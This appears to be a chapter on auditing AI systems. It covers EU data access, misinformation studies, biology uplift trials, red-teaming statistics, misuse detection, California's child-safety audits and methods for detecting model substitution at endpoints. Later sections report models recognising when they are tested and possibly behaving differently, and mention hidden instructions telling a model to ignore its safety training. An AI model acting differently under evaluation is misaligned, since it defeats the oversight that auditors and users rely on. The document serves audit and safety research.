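Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched it off did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may help to explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they switched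 Facebook's algorithm off, since an experiment that only removes an algorithm can miss its earlier effects.

### What researchers can obtain under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rights are separate from the yearly audits that the companies must commission. Researchers who meet certain conditions can request data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts, without going through a regulator.

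Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request data that isn't public. They apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can protect the data. The project must help people understand risks to the EU as a whole, such as threats to elections or public health, or how well a platform reduces them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. Within 15 days, the platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

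The data can include records of what a platform recommended and the results of its internal experiments. Researchers could therefore ask for the kind of evidence that Meta offered voluntarily in 2020, but they have no right to make a platform run a new experiment. The rules cover a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine. Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

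### From exposure to belief

An audit that counts only false claims would miss some harmful content even if its records were complete. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand combined view counts for posts about Covid-19 vaccines with experiments on how much different headlines reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated. By this measure, posts that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much damage as flagged posts. One widely seen headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine, but its wording suggested that the vaccine had killed him. To cover such content, an auditor needs a requirement about misleading impressions, and raters will find it even harder to agree on those than on facts.

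No single test covers every user's experience, because chatbots personalise their answers. The EBU found that ChatGPT's answer to a Canadian broadcaster named Canada and Mexico as the main targets of President Trump's trade war, while Perplexity's answer to a Belgian broadcaster named the European Union. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, and warn that this may have made chatbots more likely to consult English sources for questions in Hindi, the language with the lowest scores. An auditor can vary the language and location but can't easily imitate someone who has used a chatbot for a year, so donated conversations would help.

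Exposure to false content also doesn't always change what people believe. In another of the Facebook experiments, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news and knew less about current events afterwards. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. To show that a system misinforms people, an auditor has to measure what they know as well as what their feeds show them.

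Researchers have done this for chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) combines a survey of 2,499 UK adults after the 2024 general election with an experiment that tested people's knowledge before and after they researched political topics. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that about one in eight voters used chatbots for political information around the election, and reports little evidence that this left people less informed. This finding doesn't contradict the accuracy studies, because a chatbot can make factual errors and still leave its users better informed than they were.

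## Auditing for unintended use and misuse

People use AI systems in ways their makers did not plan for. Here, "unintended use" means innocent use outside a system's design, such as confiding in a general chatbot as if it were a therapist, which may harm the user. "Misuse" means deliberate use to cause harm, such as using the same chatbot to write malicious software. Auditors have to look for the two in different ways because people who misuse a system will try to hide it.

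### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The EU AI Act does not make this distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements help define this purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use that departs from it but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Neither definition mentions malice, so the person in distress and the writer of malicious software could both count as misusing the chatbot.

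These definitions work well for a narrow product. If a company sells a tool for reading adults' chest X-rays, an auditor can foresee that a busy hospital will try it on a child and can test it on children's X-rays. Advertising also counts towards intended use, so a company that promotes a chatbot as a friend for lonely evenings would struggle to rely on small print that excludes emotional support.

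Both definitions are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The Act describes a general-purpose system as one that can serve a variety of purposes. If the provider intends almost any lawful use, and there are enough users to make almost any unlawful use foreseeable, the definitions no longer help an auditor decide what to leave out. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the auditor has little to measure when that purpose is open-ended.

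Providers can narrow a system's intended purpose by prohibiting some uses. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some were already ruling out high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot, its general assistant, to filter job applications, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. That company may have changed the system's intended purpose and unknowingly become the legal provider of a high-risk system. A provider has evidently foreseen any use it bans, and an auditor should not take the ban as evidence that nobody uses the system that way.

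### Three questions with different inputs

The claim "the model is safe from misuse" is too broad to test. An auditor can divide it into three questions about what the system could help someone do, whether its safeguards prevent that help, and what people actually do with it.

| Question | Least input | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system help someone do? | Black-box access with the safeguards off, expert testers, enough time | Whether better methods would get more out of the model |
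| Do the safeguards stop it? | The product as customers receive it, skilled testers | Whether someone else would get past them |
| What do people do with it? | Deployment logs | Misuse that nobody recognised, and what users did afterwards |

It makes sense to begin with capability, because weak safeguards matter less if the model can't provide dangerous help. Auditors ask the same questions about unintended use but need different tests to answer them. An auditor of the chatbot that people treat as a therapist would check whether it recognises users in crisis, whether it reliably refers them to a person who can help, and how many users confide in it.

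### From a test score to real help

A model that answers difficult questions about virology may still be of little use to a would-be attacker. The attacker has to know what to ask, recognize wrong answers and have the manual skill to carry out the instructions. The model also has to make the attacker more capable than a search engine would, a gain researchers call uplift. Multiple-choice tests measure only what the model knows, so they don't measure uplift.

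A low score can understate what a model can do. The model may have refused to answer, lacked a tool it needed or received badly worded questions, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. An auditor who reports that a model can't do something should therefore say how hard she tried to make it succeed. She could show, for instance, that the same testers and tools got good results from the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

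*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tests several of these steps at once. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

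The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could contribute, not whether safeguards would have stopped them.

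Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate.

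Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

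The participants' experience helps to explain the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Those with access to models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, errors an expert might have noticed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so access to a model may matter less than skill in using it.

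The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the steps into a single project. It also used models that are now old, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how much a late-2026 model could help a novice or an expert.

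### Developers' risk assessments in late 2026

Anthropic has reached more worrying conclusions in its recent assessments. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 between the two, but described this as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified the next version, Mythos 5.1, the same way, again with some uncertainty.

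Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't contradict this. The models are newer than those it tested, and a person with a basic technical background may get more out of them than a novice would. The burden of proof also differs. A developer can add safeguards as a precaution without first proving that a model is dangerous, whereas the trial started by presuming that the models made no difference.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by having teams that included experts use it to work on demanding scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.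 But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without the model, because people can badly misjudge what would have happened otherwise. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without models grew more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while people who had them grew less convinced. The low feasibility scores are also hard to interpret, because the teams had serious problems with the product and its tools that the model did not necessarily cause.

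Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have put it over the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The threshold question is the more serious one for an audit, because if nobody fixes the threshold before the test, a slightly better score can always look like too small a change to matter. MCNAIR, an external reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

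### What red-teaming can show about safeguards

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, provided an expert confirms that the response would have helped the attacker. The expert is needed because a response that gets past a model's filters can still be nonsense.

If the red team finds nothing, the auditor knows only that these testers did not succeed with the time, skills and access they had. The rule of three is of little help here, because it assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A weakness that affects one request in ten million would rarely cause an accident, but someone who finds it can exploit it every time.

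The number of people looking for a weakness also matters. If each serious attempt has an independent 1 in 500 chance of finding one, a team of ten testers who each make one attempt will find nothing 98% of the time. If 2,000 outsiders each make one attempt after release, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 98%. Even an honest clean report from the ten testers is therefore almost no evidence that outsiders will fail to find a weakness.

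A red-team report should state how many people took part, what expertise they had, how long they spent and what they knew about the safeguards. Finding no weaknesses is more reassuring if the testers had better information than real attackers are likely to have. The auditor can also give the team a version with a known weakness without telling them about it. If they miss that weakness, their failure to find others is not reassuring.

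An audit that counts only the harmful requests a safeguard lets through would reward a safeguard that blocks everything. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic continued to block work that has both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. The drop in blocks could mean that the safeguards became more accurate or just more lenient. To find out, an auditor would run the same harmful and legitimate requests through the old and new versions and compare how often each version allows harmful requests and blocks legitimate ones.

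### Studying use without reading conversations

An auditor needs a system's deployment logs to learn how people use it. Because these logs are private, developers have built tools that use a model to read the conversations and show analysts only summaries.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a tool for analysing conversations with AI systems, in a 2024 paper. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. The software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that contain too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn what share of conversations concerned grief, but would not see what any one person wrote.

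In 2025, Anthropic used Clio to study unintended use of this kind in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*. It classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal, including requests for counselling, coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. The study could show what people talked about but not whether they were better or worse off a month later. To find that out, an auditor has to follow users over time, with their consent.

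*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. This figure is not comparable with one that counts conversations and uses different categories. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but an auditor concerned with children or misuse would need those records.

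Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it also hides anything that only a few people do, which is likely to include the most serious misuse. To find that misuse, a developer has to run a detector on individual conversations and let staff read some of the ones it flags, which intrudes more on users' privacy.

### Finding rare misuse

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 conversations is misuse. A detector has 99% sensitivity, which means that it flags 99% of misuse, and 99.9% specificity, which means that it leaves 99.9% of innocent conversations alone. In 10 million conversations, it would give these results:

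| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,099 | 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. If the company closed every flagged account, it would punish about 100 innocent users for each guilty one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.999%.

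A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would also flag 98 of the 99 real cases but only 10 of the false alarms, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same harmless text, such as a novelist's scene about a poisoning, could easily trigger both detectors. If the second detector instead flagged a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 1,000 would remain, and only 9% of alarms would be correct.

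The number of alarms is also a poor guide to how common misuse is. In this example, the detector would raise about 10,000 alarms even if nobody misused the system. An auditor who thought the false alarm rate was 0.10% when it was really 0.11% would estimate 11 cases of misuse per 100,000 conversations instead of 1, even after correcting for the detector's errors with the formula for imperfect raters.

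Checking what the detector misses is harder still. If it caught only half of the misuse, about one in 200,000 unflagged conversations would contain misuse. An auditor would need to read about 600,000 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. She can instead plant invented examples of misuse and count how many the detector flags, but this measures its sensitivity only to the kinds of misuse she thought of.

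### What a developer's misuse report adds

Developers catch some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). One operation used a network of fake dating apps to defraud users. Others involved systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

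Such cases prove that misuse happened, which no capability test can do. They can also show how criminals combine a model with other resources. For cyber operations, Anthropic tried to judge how much AI had increased the attackers' speed, scale and depth. These judgments are useful but uncertain, because nobody can observe the same attack without AI.

The cases can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic calls them its most notable and novel examples and says they "aren't typical misuse". The page counts, 37 for cyber operations and four for scams and fraud, don't indicate how common each type is either. To estimate that, an auditor would need to know how many conversations the company screened, how many it flagged and reviewed, and how it chose which cases to publish.

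All but one of the cases involved models below Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos models might work well, fewer people might have used those models, or the company might not yet have detected their misuse. Someone with the logs could begin to separate these explanations by comparing confirmed misuse per million conversations on each model, provided reviewers had searched each model's conversations equally hard.

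### Users, tools and other systems

How much harm a model can help cause depends partly on the tools and access it has. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. A test in an ordinary chat window could miss much of this ability. Auditors have to test the model with the tools an attacker could plausibly obtain and record which ones they used.

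The risk of misuse also depends on who can use a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos. An auditor can therefore test capabilities once for both products but needs to test the safeguards separately. Much of the protection for Mythos comes from checking applicants, so the auditor should examine how Anthropic verifies their identity, whom it has rejected and whether approved organisations share their access.

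Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. A finding that a model's safeguards work depends partly on the company's security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. People may also use several companies' products for one operation, so no single company's logs would contain all of it.

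The fourth heading covers harm from innocent use, which may involve no attack and no obvious malfunction. A chatbot could give a lonely teenager a hundred kind replies that are each harmless but together discourage him from talking to anyone else. An auditor who scored each reply separately would pass them all, so she has to examine whole conversations, preferably several weeks of them.

### California's child safety audits

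In September 2026, California passed SB 1119, a law on harms of this kind. It is also called Adam's Law, named for a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to a chatbot. The law covers companion chatbots and takes its definition of them from an earlier law, SB 243. As Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243*, that definition depends on what a system with humanlike responses can do. SB 1119 could therefore cover a general assistant even if its maker never meant it to be a companion, so the law avoids part of the difficulty with intended purpose.

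*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to reduce the risks they find. The assessment must cover physical, financial and severe emotional harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. An operator that tests only with public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. These duties begin on 1 July 2027.

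An outside auditor then reports whether the operator has established policies and practices to comply with the law and has followed them. The report must describe:

- the policies meant to meet each requirement
- the measures taken against risks to children, with documentation of tests of whether they work
- the controls on default settings, crisis response, advertising and children's data
- any material deviations from the law, with an explanation
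- the operator's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them.

Some of the duties are easy to check. A child may chat for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings, so an auditor could open test accounts and time the chats. Other duties are much vaguer, such as taking reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or expressing romantic interest. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless it is a regulated medical device designed for that purpose.

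The duty is to take reasonable measures, so one bad reply doesn't prove a breach, and the law doesn't specify a failure rate that would. The auditor has to decide how much flattery is excessive and how often a chatbot may lapse before the measures stop being reasonable, and competent auditors could disagree about both. If the operator stated its measures and limits in advance, the auditor could at least test those.

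Under the crisis rules, an operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent with a linked account, if that would not endanger the child, or give the child easy access to a crisis line. Because of the base-rate problem, most alarms could be false even with a good detector. Offering a helpline to a child who doesn't need one does little harm, but telling a parent about a private conversation may do more, so an auditor should examine the error rates for each response separately.

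The law entitles auditors to all the documentation they reasonably need, though the operator may require them to read it on its premises and may restrict note-taking. It does not expressly let them query the chatbot or analyse its logs. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company tested its crisis protocol without learning how the chatbot responds to children who are actually in crisis. The auditor could argue that records of real conversations count as necessary documentation, but the operator might object on privacy grounds.

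The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots launched later. Operators must repeat them every two years, and also before any substantial modification that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, regardless of how many children use their chatbots.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules. The second applies if AB 1405, the state's law on registering AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists that law as enacted on 9 September, so the second version will probably apply. Both versions require the same five descriptions. The first also sets its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, while the second leaves these matters to other laws.

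## Whether the system audited is the system in use

Under California's SB 1119, two years can pass between audits of a chatbot, and the operator may change the chatbot many times in between. An audit finding covers one version of a system, set up in one way and used over one period. To judge whether the finding still applies, a reader needs to know what has changed since.

After an audit, a company may train its model further, replace it, or store its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. It may also connect the model to new tools, such as web search, or change the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025, and that the company behind Grok blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents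 and a bad update for the other.

Changing an AI system's instructions can change a safety finding even if the model stays the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this by updating the instructions in claude.ai, its own chat product. A business that builds a chatbot on the same model writes its own instructions, so an audit of claude.ai is weak evidence of how that chatbot would respond.

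Filters can even change which model answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, an older model answered about 8% of the tasks in its place. The score therefore describes a blend of two models, and it could change if Anthropic adjusted the filters without changing either model. Another tester, Vals AI, provided more information by publishing two scores: one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

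Some changes to a system are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

A finding can also go out of date because the system's users change. Imagine a chatbot that gets doses wrong in 1 in 1,000 English answers and 1 in 50 Portuguese ones. If Portuguese questions rise from 1% to 20% of the total, its overall error rate rises from 0.12% to 0.48%. An audit report should therefore give the dates of its evidence as well as the system's version. The dispute over Facebook's algorithm change in the middle of a study illustrates why.

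### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Software sends queries to a model through an address called an endpoint. Several companies may sell access to the same model through their own endpoints. An outsider can't see what is running behind an endpoint, but can compare samples of answers from different endpoints, or from the same endpoint at different times.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a standard version of the test. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint. She then measures how closely pairs of answers to the same prompt match, by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and calculates

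distance = (average match within the first sample) + (average match within the second) − 2 × (average match between the two)

If answers from the same source match at 30% of positions and answers from different sources match at 24%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. The distance should be close to zero if both sources serve the same model. To see whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two new groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, she concludes that the models differ.

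In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It almost always detected when an unrelated model had been substituted. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

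A provider secretly serving a different model might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times, and route those queries to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each of 100 ordinary-looking prompts only once. The auditor generates 100 answers to each prompt on her own copy of the model, scores these and the provider's answer by how predictable their wording is, and finds where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks across the 100 prompts will be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

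The test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety training. It was much worse at detecting mild compression, to 8 bits per weight. It raised an alarm 5% to 13% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance, when averaged over every share of queries that a provider might divert to the compressed model. The test also requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

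An outsider can check whether a closed model has changed by comparing its endpoint's current answers with earlier ones. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. The test costs very little to run, but it requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

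The 2026 test by Chauvin and colleagues needs only ordinary answers. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always picks the most likely next token, so a slight change to the weights rarely alters its answer. The auditor therefore looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. Both tokens appear in her reference sample, but after even a small change the model usually gives only one of them. She later checks the model by sending five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model with exact ties would give the same token all three times on a quarter of the prompts, but would do so on all five in only about one in 1,000 checks. A public changelog confirms one of the eight changes the team found this way, in which the provider Together AI had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

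| Method | Queries per check | What else the auditor needs | Result on live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching characters (Gao and colleagues) | 250 | 250 answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Ranking answers (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 | Her own copy of the model | 2 of 4 clearly differed from the auditor's copy |
| First-token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 24, one an hour | An endpoint that returns probabilities | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over 4 months |
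| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 15 | 50 earlier answers to each of five prompts | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days |

Unofficial resellers may be a bigger problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found evidence consistent with substitution at some of the reseller endpoints it audited. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by which facts it can and can't recall. In tests, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and didn't wrongly reject any of the 16 genuine endpoints. Sixteen is too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 17%, which matters if a reseller could lose business over the result.

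An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the system has become worse. At one endpoint, the character-matching test raised an alarm because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If a company removed a filter on biology questions, the system's answer to "x" would probably stay the same, and a test using that prompt would miss the change. The auditor also has to test the product people use, because the model's endpoint may lack that product's instructions and tools.

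### Models that recognise a test

Even when an auditor tests the right version, the model may behave differently than it does in real use if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange, according to Dataconomy (2025). Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

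More recent figures are higher, but they were measured differently and are not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report published with the model in November 2026, gives 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from an automated audit in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal values connect its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Anthropic had already noted that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so counting explicit remarks would miss some of it.

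OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about matters such as how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI defines metagaming broadly enough to include evaluation awareness, so its rates can't be compared with Anthropic's. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

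The more tests the model recognised, the less a clean result shows. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1%. But if the model recognised 43% of the tests and behaved well in those because it recognised them, only the other 1,710 count as evidence, and the bound rises to 0.18%. If it recognised 99%, only 30 count and the bound is about 10%. Even these bounds may be too low, because the tests with the greatest opportunity for harm may also be the easiest to recognise.

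Awareness of a test need not improve a model's behaviour. The model might do something harmful because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains mainly that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This is a serious omission, since a reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of the transcripts can't tell how to adjust the other results. An auditor could estimate the effect by running each scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the model's behaviour. With white-box access, she could also try suppressing the internal values that represent awareness of a test.

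### Checking that the evidence is representative

An auditee can supply evidence that does not represent its system, either by accident or deliberately, as the dishonest developer did in the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Auditors can guard against this in several ways.

The simplest approach is for the auditor to choose the period and draw a random sample from the full records herself. If the company chooses which 5,000 conversations to hand over, they may not be typical, however many there are. To check that the records are complete, she can hold some conversations with the product through ordinary accounts and later look for them in the logs. If the company had deleted 5% of conversations at random, 59 planted ones would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Some of the planted conversations should be embarrassing to the company, because a company with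 something to hide would delete that kind.

Unannounced tests make it harder for a company to prepare a special version for the auditor. They work best when the auditor uses ordinary accounts and sends ordinary-looking requests. She can't use them before release, and the company may still recognise her by her payment details or pattern of use. For tests that need special access, Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the audited company can neither watch nor influence the testing. They cite regulators' test facilities for food, medical devices and vehicle emissions as precedents.

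Signed version records, such as those from a secure enclave, can show whether the system in use is the one that was audited. The signed fingerprint should cover the standing instructions and filter settings as well as the model, or the company could change those without changing the fingerprint. Another check takes less effort if the provider tells the auditor the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) explains that knowing the seed makes the model's output nearly deterministic, so the auditor can rerun a query on a trusted copy and expect almost the same answer.

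Finally, an auditor with access to deployment logs can grade a random sample of real conversations the same way she grades her tests. If the failure rate is 0.1% in the tests and 0.5% in the logs, the tests were too easy or too unlike real use. Logs may also reduce the problem of evaluation awareness. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, OpenAI found in December 2025 that awareness was "far lower" in evaluations based on production data than in its pre-deployment tests.

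Auditors can't check whether the system they audited is the one in use if the company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, with a fair process for settling disputes. For the most demanding audits, they suggest tracking the company's use of computing power, which could reveal a model the company never mentioned.

### Continuous audit

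In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion should remain valid only while its assumptions hold. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and the way customers reach the model. It would also define what counts as a material change, meaning one big enough to require a new review. The company would warn the auditor of upcoming changes, and after a material change the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. A certificate could also expire after a fixed time.

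How often the auditor checks something would depend on how fast it changes. She might examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including the endpoint's behaviour, its settings and how people use it. It would alert the auditor when the system departed from the certified conditions.

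Reviews after incidents are useful because an audit's conclusion can change without a new version of the system. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". In its August risk report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

The hardest part is defining a material change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as material for AI systems, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds. SB 1119 leaves whether a change is material largely to the operator's risk assessment, so an outside monitor would be a useful check.

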